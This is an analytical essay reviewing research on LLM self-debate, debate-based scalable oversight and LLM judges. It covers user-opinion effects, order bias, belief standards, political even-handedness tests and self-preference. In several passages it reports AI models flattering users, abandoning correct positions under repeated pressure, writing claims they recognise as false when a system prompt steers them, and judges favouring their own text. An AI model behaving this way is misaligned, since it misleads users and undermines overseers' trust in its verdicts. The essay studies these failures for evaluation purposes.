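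None of these checks works directly on the question of whether to ban cars, because no answer is known to be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels the validity of each user claim in advance, which is just as hard to do for a contested opinion. A better approach is to keep the argument the same and change who makes it. If a judge favours the ban more when the user supports it than when a stranger does, the judge is deferring to the user, whatever the merits of the ban. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed unsupported factual claims more often when they came from the user than when they came from a neutral third party.

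### "I think X, but argue both sides"

A neutral request to argue both sides and name a winner resembles the side-by-side setting. It gives the model no user's view to lean towards, so it should remove that bias but not the effects of order, length and wording. Kim and Khashabi's figures don't show that it would make the verdict accurate or that every model would benefit.

If the user adds "I think X" to a self-debate, the model may again lean toward X. This is a prediction, because no published study appears to have measured how a user's stated opinion affects the verdict in a self-debate.

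Christian and Mazor (2026) ran the closest test in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up, with a paragraph from each party. The model always read both paragraphs in full. Only the order of the paragraphs and which one was labelled "my side" changed.

The label shifted the log-odds of siding with a given party by an average of 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen2.5 7B. In a dispute that the model would otherwise find evenly balanced, a shift of 9.34 could move the probability of siding with that party from about 1% to 99%. Showing a model both arguments side by side therefore doesn't stop its verdict from depending on which one belongs to the user.

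The results may not fully carry over. A party to a quarrel has more at stake than someone with an opinion about traffic, and both models are old and had to answer in one word. Siding with the user always meant answering "You", so a bias toward that word would look like sycophancy.

It is also unclear which way the bias runs. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) had models settle factual bets between the user and a friend. The user was right half the time, but GPT-4o named the user as winner in 53% of cases and a Gemini 2.5 model in 56%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large named the user in only 43% and 45%. Their lean against the user disappeared when the prompt gave only one person's answer and asked whether it was right. The researchers suggest that these models overcorrect when favouring the user would make someone else lose the bet. But this prompt also changed the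 possible answers from "You" or "Friend" to "Yes" or "No", so a bias against the word "You" could also explain the result.

When the user was wrong, the Gemini model sided with them 12.5% of the time if their claim came first and 23.9% if it came last. In a self-debate prompt, an opinion at the end may therefore influence the model more than the same opinion at the start.

A user's opinion could sway a model more if the user gives reasons for it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added "My take" and a wrong answer to probability problems. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, both among the best at the plain problems, became highly vulnerable to the wrong answer when it came with a justification written by another model. But a confident opinion can backfire. In one scenario from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, replacing a question about who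 was to blame with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" led three of four models to blame the narrator.

To test the prediction, an experimenter could have a judge read the same speeches under three prompts: one with no opinion, one with "I think the city should ban cars", and one with "I think the city should keep cars". The difference between the judge's verdicts under the last two would measure its lean towards the user. Running new debates under each prompt would also include any effect of the opinion on the speeches. Such an effect is plausible because Carro and colleagues' debaters often chose a side to suit the judge described to them.

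Telling the judge to ignore the user's opinion may not work. The instruction "Do not be sycophantic" turned GPT-4.1's lean towards the user into a significant lean against them, and Qwen2.5 7B kept a strong lean under every instruction that Christian and Mazor tried. They had more success when they showed the model the verdict of a copy that had seen the parties only as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so a small lean towards the user remained. In a self-debate, the experimenter can use the blind copy's verdict directly.

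### Pressure over many turns and views left unsaid

A user who dislikes the verdict can keep arguing, and newer models often concede. In Tang and colleagues' conversations about false beliefs, GPT-5.6 Terra had conceded in 25% of cases after 5 turns and 65% after 25. Claude Sonnet 5 had conceded in 42% and 74%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51% and 97%. These figures include the 2% to 6% of cases in which the model never stated the correct position. Models conceded less often when the conversation was about stereotypes, in 20% to 62% of cases by turn 25.

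Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic. The simulated user chose its tactics as it went along, so this isn't a controlled comparison. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, by contrast, an emotional tone made judges from 2026 reject an answer they were comparing with another. Emotion may therefore help a user persuade a model in conversation but count against a written argument when a judge compares it with another.

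In Suttle and Lillis's one-sided legal trials, Claude models gave way far more often to a user's argument in the same conversation. This also suggests recording the first verdict rather than a later one. But even the first verdict can favour the user. In an example from *FIGS* (2026), a user who had changed the locks on a relative asked to be told that this was proportionate. Grok 4.6 agreed at once, then reversed itself later in the conversation.

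The user's view may also reach the judge without appearing in the prompt. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people and asked models for personal advice with and without that history. A summary of the user, like the ones chatbots keep as memory, increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. On political topics, the models' explanations moved towards the user's outlook only when the model could infer it correctly. A neutrally worded self-debate should therefore start in a fresh session with memory switched off.

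Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy scores before preference training, which rewards the answers that people rate highly. Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, but it raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

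In one of those benchmarks, which is close to a user saying "I think X", a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The finished models chose the user's position 92–94% of the time, up from 71–72% before any instruction training. Over the same stages, the models became less likely to abandon a right answer when challenged. A model that keeps its right answers under challenge may therefore still echo a user's opinions, and most self-debates are about opinions.

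### A judge facing two debaters

Even if the prompt doesn't include a user's view, the judge could defer to a debater. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on questions from CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro. Unlike debaters held to an assigned side, these debaters gave their own answers and could change them.

When two copies of Qwen began with one right and one wrong answer, a third copy acting as judge ended up with the wrong one 41% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro. Choosing at random would give 50%. Not every mistake was the judge's own, because both debaters could have settled on the wrong answer before it decided.

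GPT-5-mini rated how much each participant echoed others instead of reasoning independently. Across the CommonsenseQA set-ups, these ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned right answers, and at 0.64 with how often the judge failed to reach the right answer after a disagreement. The instructions for rating the judge treated putting agreement above "correct judgment" as a sign of sycophancy, so the judge's mistakes may have raised its ratings.

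Yao and colleagues also gave the judge eight personalities, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagreed to a "peacemaker" that sought harmony, but accuracy barely changed. One reason may be that the researchers measured accuracy over all the questions, including those on which the debaters agreed and left the judge no choice. Another possible reason is that two opposed debaters give an agreeable judge no single view to side with, whereas a user who says "I think X" does give it one.

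## Questions with a right answer and how often the correct side wins

The questions Yao and colleagues used had right answers, unlike the question of whether to ban cars, so they could count their judge's mistakes. If the merits decide debates, the correct side should win most of them, and the judge should be right more often after a debate than when it answers alone.

### Judges that couldn't read the story

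The best-known positive result comes from Khan and colleagues. Two copies of one model debated questions about a story that the judge could not read, one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Model judges were close to chance when they heard no speeches. They were right 54% of the time after hearing a single consultant, which argued for the wrong answer in half the runs, and 76% of the time after a debate. When they could read the story themselves, they were right 92.5% of the time.

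Much of the improvement seems to have come from the quotations, which a judge that has already read the story doesn't need. The judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, and better than usual when debaters could quote but not argue. Human judges, who were right 88% of the time with debate, made most of their mistakes when the correct side had chosen its quotations badly.

### Giving up on the wrong side

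Khan and colleagues also found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards honesty and to the difficulty of writing a plausible proof of something false. The stories reduced the problem because a debater could usually find a quotation that seemed to support its side. Still, a small change to the consultant's prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of the questions. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project that ended mainly because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy coding questions.

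Concessions make a debate look better at finding the truth than it is. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would be right every time without weighing any arguments, and the verdict would only reflect what the debaters already believed. In a self-debate, a model that is mistaken about the answer might concede when defending the correct side. Experimenters should therefore count concessions separately before crediting the judge with correct verdicts.

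### A stronger critic for a weaker judge

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge saw everything the debaters saw. One instance of a stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem, and another instance, the critic, read the solution and decided whether to agree with it. Both then wrote rebuttals simultaneously, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. Because the critic could choose its side instead of being assigned one, neither debater had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong.

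The researchers used 976 programming tasks, 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and more than 700 competition maths problems. They compared the full debate with three simpler formats. In the first, the judge saw only the solution. In the second, it also read the proposer's defence, but there was no critic. In the third, it read the solution and the critic's first assessment, but no rebuttals.

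They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1. For correct solutions, let *P* be the share of the solutions the judge accepted that were correct, and *R* the share of correct solutions that it accepted. The F1 score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The score for wrong solutions uses the judge's rejections in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The table shows the scores multiplied by 100.

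| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | With proposer's defence | With critic's first assessment | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
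| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat one-sided advice in five of the eight rows. But in maths, every judge did worse with the proposer's defence than with the solution alone, so debate could beat one-sided advice there without improving on the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate raised the score by 15 to 19 points in three rows and by 5 in a fourth. In the other four, the change was between −5 and +1 points.

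The size of the benefit also depends on the judge's prompt. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested the larger Qwen pair on the programming tasks with a simpler judging prompt. Debate's lead over one-sided advice fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better with the simpler prompt when there was no critic.

The rebuttals made little difference, changing the score by 2 points or less in every row except one, where they lowered it by 5. Khan and colleagues also found that extra rounds didn't make judges more accurate.

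Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) found a benefit from rebuttals in a different test, in which one model wrote many solutions and a judge's scores determined which one was selected. Adding a rebuttal after the critique made the selected solution correct more often for programming tasks and visual puzzles, but less often for formal proofs. The main test had only 28 questions, so it is weak evidence about which tasks benefit.

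### Whether the score favours debate

A reader of the June study objected that F1 is higher when a judge accepts and rejects solutions in more equal numbers, even if it is guessing. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it accepts half of all solutions and about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. One-sided advice tends to make judges accept more solutions, so debate could score higher than one-sided advice without helping the judge tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

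Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted solutions as often as the real judges did. For the larger Qwen pair on programming tasks, the random scores were 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with one-sided advice. That difference of about 1 point is too small to explain the observed gap of 14 points.

They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. A random judge scores 50% on this measure however many solutions it accepts. Debate still beat one-sided advice by 13 to 14 points in the three rows with the largest gains and by about 6 in two of the maths rows. The objection to F1 is valid in general, but it doesn't overturn these results. The reply doesn't address the other weakness, that one-sided advice can be worse than no advice.

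### Whether the judge only ratifies the critic

A judge can benefit from a critic by checking its objections or by trusting it. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge classified 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. The figures were 90% and 56% for gpt-oss, and 78% and 52% for the smaller Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, although it was prompted to verify the solution itself.

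Some of the drop may come from the difficulty of the problems, because a critic is more likely to be wrong about a hard problem and the judge would find that problem harder too. A better test would show the judge a correct critique and a wrong critique of the same solution.

The May paper looked at what the judges wrote and found that, in the three pairings where debate helped, they did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a debate. The gpt-oss judge, whose score debate didn't improve, did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after one-sided advice but only 31% after a debate. So the judges that benefited were not just copying a conclusion. Their scores still ended up within 3 points of the critic's, possibly because they checked the critic's objections without looking for errors the critic had missed.

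Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. Being better at solving the problems was not enough. In the larger Qwen pair, the debater solved 74% of the programming tasks and the judge 65%. In the smaller pair, the debater solved 65% and the judge 52%. The smaller pair had the wider gap, but its critic was less than 1 point better than its judge at assessing solutions, and debate didn't help. The rule is plausible but not established, since the study tested only five pairings.

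A critic's advantage also doesn't guarantee that arguments will help. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako let two debaters propose their own solutions and let the judge reject both. When both solutions to a programming task were wrong, a GPT-5-nano judge was right 62% of the time after separate one-sided defences but only 11% after a debate. The judge seems to have treated the debate as if one of the two confident debaters had to be right. A self-debate between two wrong answers could cause the same mistake.

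### Judges with true or false beliefs

The studies so far measured judges' knowledge but didn't try to change it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether debate could correct a false belief. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, and another copy defended a false one. The judges were people or other models, and each chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

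About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve after one-sided advice. These percentages are consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. Because the group started below 50%, some of the rise could have come from people becoming unsure and guessing. The final 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

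Results from a second group are better evidence that people learned something. Its members went from 52% to 63% before discussing the debate with one another, although that rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains for people with mainstream and sceptical views.

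The model judges had mixed results. In one condition, they used only their own knowledge. In another, a system prompt gave them a general belief that was true in half the runs and false in the other half. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Judge | Own knowledge, before | Own knowledge, after | Assigned belief, before | Assigned belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
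| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly when the models used their own knowledge, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did when they were assigned beliefs. The averages also combine opposite effects. When the models had a false belief, accuracy fell after the debate from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

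These falls may have happened because the debates made it clearer which statement suited the judge's role, not because the false side argued better. The debaters had to connect their statements to the general belief, and the prompt told the judge to answer from an assigned perspective unless the debate gave strong enough reasons to change its mind. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models handle an assigned view than about a model's real prior.

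### When the judge knows as much as the debaters

In a self-debate, the judge has the same knowledge as the debaters unless the experimenter hides a document from it. The debate can't add facts the model doesn't know, only reasoning it wouldn't have done if asked directly, such as a search for flaws in its first answer. Elasky and colleagues consider it necessary for the critic to be better than the judge at recognising a correct answer. A critic with the same parameters as the judge should be about equally good at this, so that advantage is mostly missing.

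Two studies from 2024 compared self-debate with direct answers. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 argue for two possible answers and then judge the debate. They tested this on ten benchmarks, and the verdicts were less accurate than GPT-4's direct answers on all but TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The comparison slightly favored direct answers, because the researchers used the best result from several ways of prompting GPT-4 to answer directly.

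Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On five sets of questions where the judge had all the information, the model was less accurate after judging a debate between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Of the weaker models that judged the same debates, GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, and that models may have been trained less on judging debates than on answering questions.

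Both models are old, and no equally direct test of a leading 2026 model seems to have been published. But there is a general reason why a capable model may gain little. Let *a* be the share of questions it answers correctly on its own. Suppose the debate corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and overturns a share *h* of its right ones. Its accuracy after the debate is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*

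This is higher than *a* only if *c*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For a model that is right half the time, the debate only has to correct wrong answers at a higher rate than it overturns right ones. For a model that is right 85% of the time, about where Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 began, the debate has to correct wrong answers at almost six times the rate at which it overturns right ones (0.85/0.15 = 5.7).

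Assigning the sides makes it harder for judges to find the right answer, because one instance has to make the best case it can for a wrong one. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked models to work together to find exactly where they disagreed. Non-expert judges were right 62.1% of the time after this exchange and 49.2% after a standard debate.

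Shared errors are also a problem. If a model has learned a false fact, the copy defending the correct answer may have no good arguments for it, and the judge may accept the error because it has learned the same false fact. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Khan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 debaters often lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case. Elasky and colleagues raise a similar concern that the critic and judge in their own pairings may overlook the same mistakes because they come from one model family.

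When self-debate improves on a single answer, the extra computation may be the reason. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models that exchanged answers and could revise them. The exchange changed 7.6% of answers from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, a net gain of 3.6 points. But a vote among independent answers was at least as accurate using the same amount of computation. A fair test of self-debate would therefore compare its verdicts with a vote among direct answers that used as much computation. It would also count how many answers the debate corrected and how many it made wrong.

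## What a verdict can show about the model's dispositions

Unlike a maths problem, the car ban has no known right answer to check a verdict against. If the ban wins 70% of a model's self-debates, the model may favour the ban or write better speeches for it, or the experimenter may have set up the debate in a way that helps that side.

### Three readings of a repeated win

On the first reading, the model leans towards the ban. If so, it should pick the ban when asked directly, when judging other models' speeches, and under either wording of the motion. If it does all of this, a single lean would explain results that would otherwise require several coincidences.

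The second reading is that the text the model learned from may contain more arguments for the ban, or better ones. The model could then write a stronger speech for the ban without favouring it, and a fair judge would be right to name the ban as the winner.

The third reading is that the ban wins because of the set-up. If the case for the ban always comes first and the motion always proposes the ban, running more debates only repeats the same advantage. With some judges, order and labels alone have had effects large enough to produce a 70% win rate.

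The readings make different predictions when the experimenter changes one part of the debate and keeps the rest.

| Change | The judge leans towards the ban | The model writes better for the ban | The set-up favours the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order | The ban keeps its edge | The ban keeps its edge | The edge goes if order caused it |
| Reword the motion, with the same speeches | The ban keeps its edge | The ban keeps its edge | The edge goes if wording caused it |
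| Another model writes both speeches | The ban keeps its edge | The edge goes, unless the new writer has the same strength | The ban keeps its edge |
| Another model judges | The edge goes, unless the new judge shares the lean | The ban keeps its edge | The edge stays only if the new judge has the same bias |

A better case for the ban would survive all four changes, and so would a lean that every model shares.

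More than one reading can be partly right. Each cell in the invented results below gives the percentage of debates the ban wins, averaged over both orders and both wordings.

| Writer of both speeches | Original model judges | New model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 62 |
| New model | 60 | 52 |

The original model's speeches add 10 points under either judge (70 against 60, and 62 against 52). Its judging adds 8 points with either set of speeches. The self-debate result is 20 points above an even split, of which 10 come from the writing, 8 from the judging, and 2 from something else. These figures are relative to one other model. If the new judge leans against the ban by 3 points, the original judge leans towards it by only 5.

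*Arbiters of Ambivalence* crossed debaters with judges in this way but reported ties instead of winners, so its results can't fill in such a table.

The first two readings may also share a cause, because training text that supplies better arguments for the ban could also make the model favour it. Elbouanani and colleagues changed which users' arguments copies of one model adopted by training the copies on articles from different encyclopedias. Better writing for one side is therefore not evidence that a model has no lean.

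### When a lean counts as a belief

The definition of a disposition given at the start requires a lean to persist when the judge changes, which rules out a quirk of one judge. In a self-debate, however, the judge is the model under study, so a lean in its verdicts is a fact about that model even if other judges don't share it. To count as a disposition, a judge's lean must instead persist when the writers change.

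A model's lean toward one side is not enough to show that it holds a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting a representation inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation here is a pattern of internal activity that marks a statement as true or false, and it can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

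They look inside the model because they doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs from its behaviour alone. An experimenter can learn what a person believes by offering bets, since the person wants to win money. A model can't collect its winnings, and it may not care about them. The same doubt applies to the bets that Prasad and Nguyen's debaters placed on their own victories.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Researchers can test this only on settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". At best, researchers could find a representation that works on settled facts and hope that it also works for the car ban.

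On contested questions, coherence is easier to test than correctness. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it would be incoherent to believe that it is both or neither. A coherent model should also give the same answer when a statement is reworded and the opposite answer when it is negated. Asking the model about both "should" and "should not" tests the negation requirement using only its answers.

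In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein used negation to test probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had therefore not learned to detect truth in general.

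Coherence alone also doesn't establish belief. Judgments that track "most Westerners believe this" can be just as consistent as judgments that track "this is true". A model that tracked the majority opinion in its training text could favour the car ban under every order and wording, and still only be reproducing what people tend to write about car bans.

Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the internal direction separating true from false differed even between plain and negated statements about cities.

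A model uses a representation if it relies on that representation to produce text. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If an experimenter shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. A comparable debate experiment would alter the judge's representation of a claim such as "banning cars reduces pollution" and check whether the verdict changed.

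Even that would capture only part of a verdict about what a city should do. The ban's supporters may believe it would clean the air, but they must also value clean air above convenience. The four conditions were designed for beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein consider it unclear whether models have preferences at all.

The "beliefs" in debate experiments meet these conditions only to a modest extent. Carro and colleagues repeated and paraphrased their questions, which tests only part of coherence, and they describe their own method as relatively weak.

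### Opinions that depend on how someone asks

A more modest claim is that a model expresses consistent opinions, whatever goes on inside it. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim with the 62 political statements that Rennard and colleagues later used in their debates. The test offers four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten of twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts that pushed the models to choose one of these answers.

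Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models from 2024 or earlier the four options without instructing them to pick one. Three GPT models and Zephyr, a small open model, never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave one only 76% of the time. Of the 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 63 argued for both sides and only 6 were refusals.

Some researchers argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is poor evidence about the model. The same objection applies to a self-debate in which the judge may not call a tie. The verdict shows which side the model picks when it has to pick one, which may still be useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model would otherwise have taken a side.

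Across ten slightly different versions of the opening question, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

Finally, the two models had to take a clear stance in a longer text, such as a blog post. Compared with the multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's majority answer changed on 19 statements and Mistral's on 23. All 42 changes went from agreement to disagreement. This one-sided pattern looks more like an effect of the format than a change of political outlook. In a sample of 200 of the longer texts, the models disagreed with the statement 79% of the time. If a model disagrees with most statements it is given, its apparent politics will depend on which views the test presents.

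In the multiple-choice test, both models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side under all ten openings, although their exact positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. They also gave the same answer to some statements however the researchers asked. Röttger and colleagues therefore leave open that models have some stable opinions, and they recommend robustness tests, realistic tasks, and "local rather than global claims". For the car debate, a local claim would be that a particular model, judging under a particular prompt, favours the ban across a stated range of orders and wordings.

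Later researchers have continued to use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it by citing a 2024 study by Rozado, in which the direction of models' political lean was consistent across different questionnaires. This consistency is some evidence that the lean doesn't come from one test's odd statements, but a bias caused by the questionnaire format could still affect all of them. The 2025 paper limits its conclusions to positions on the test and makes no claim about unconstrained political reasoning.

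In Elbouanani and colleagues' free-text conversations about the same statements, the models still favoured progressive positions. This doesn't show that the exact questionnaire scores were right, but it makes it less likely that the questionnaire's format alone produced the general progressive lean.

### Role-play, skill and willingness

A debate speech is weaker evidence of a model's opinion than a direct answer is, because the experimenter assigned the speech's conclusion. Röttger and colleagues discuss a broader version of this point, which Shanahan and colleagues made about base models, which have learned only to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues see such a model as less like a person with opinions than like a performer who can play many characters. In a debate, the experimenter assigns the character through the instructions, and the speech shows how well the model can play it. Similarly,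 a barrister's closing speech shows skill but is little evidence of whether the barrister thinks the client is innocent.

A recent test supports the view that models can argue well for claims they reject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on MASK, which measures how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself more often than other recent Claude models, mainly because it was more likely to follow a system prompt that steered it towards a false claim. For instance, it wrote that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, it recognised that the claim was false and treated the request as low in harm.

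But the models people use are no longer base models. Röttger and colleagues point out that later training gives them default positions and behaviours, and suggest that the models they tested fell somewhere between a single stable character and an unlimited number of different ones. Those defaults can show more in a judge with no assigned side than in a debater, but a prompt that tells the judge to reward evidence or stay objective also shapes the verdict.

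The role-play view also doesn't explain why a model might argue one side better than the other. Suppose a model writes a vivid speech for the ban and a dull one for keeping cars, under instructions that differ only in the side. The model was playing a role in both speeches, so role-play can't account for the difference. The model is either less able or less willing to argue for cars, and that is a lasting trait even if no conviction lies behind it. It also affects users, since the shopkeeper who wants help opposing the ban gets a worse speech than the cyclist who supports it.

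We can learn little about what a model favours from one speech, but comparing its speeches for both sides can reveal a difference in skill or effort. To find out which, an experimenter could give the model a list of good points for the weaker side. If the new speech is as strong as its rival, the model probably lacked material. If it still hedges or concedes, the model was more likely unwilling than unable to argue that side well.

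### Comparing the two speeches without a winner

Anthropic, which develops Claude, treats unequal help as a form of political bias. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one favouring Democratic healthcare policy and one favouring Republican policy. A grader then compares the responses. The grader doesn't have to decide which policy is better, so the grader's view of the issue should matter less than in a debate.

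The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts include requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. The main score, even-handedness, depends on whether the two responses are similarly helpful, deep and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader separately records whether responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

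With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The conditions weren't identical. For example, the Claude models had a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

A Claude model might favor other Claude models when grading them, so Anthropic tried other graders on a subset of prompts. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% agreement between people in a similar evaluation. The two graders' overall scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86, but with so few models, Llama's much lower score could produce a high correlation by itself.

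The graders differed most over Llama. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A speech like that would probably lose a debate.

The 2026 models score higher or about the same. In September, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from humorous stories with a political message and from requests to persuade the user, the task closest to a debate speech. In June, Anthropic had found Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 within about one percentage point of one another. All three were more even-handed with extended thinking, which had brought no significant improvement in the 2025 tests.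 The evaluation has changed, so exact comparisons between years are unreliable.

These scores are good evidence that recent Claude models rarely give one side plainly worse help, but they can't rule out a small, steady advantage in persuasiveness. Two speeches may have similar depth and evidence, and so pass the test, even if a judge would choose one of them 55% of the time. The published scores also don't show which side received the better response in the pairs that failed. A model with a high score could still lean consistently toward one side if all its failures hurt the other.

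A good score may also reflect training more than an absence of opinions. Anthropic rewards Claude for treating political viewpoints with equal depth and reinforces this through the system prompt. It has also trained for answers that wouldn't let anyone identify the model as conservative or liberal. A model could learn to write two equally good speeches and still favour one of them as judge. Running the same speeches through both tests would show whether even-handed writing and even-handed judging go together.

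### Whether judges prefer text they can predict

If the speeches are equally good, a judge's taste in writing could still decide the verdict. Many models prefer their own writing to that of others, which researchers call self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it with chatbot answers that people had already compared. Their score is

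bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people did) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that people did)

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in 118 of 278, or 42.4%. The difference is 52 percentage points, the largest of the eight models tested.

The score probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so some of the 278 exceptions may have been careless votes or matters of taste. A fair judge would disagree with some of those votes and so score above zero. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares each judge with three other models acting as reference judges, and finds that response style and later training influence self-preference.

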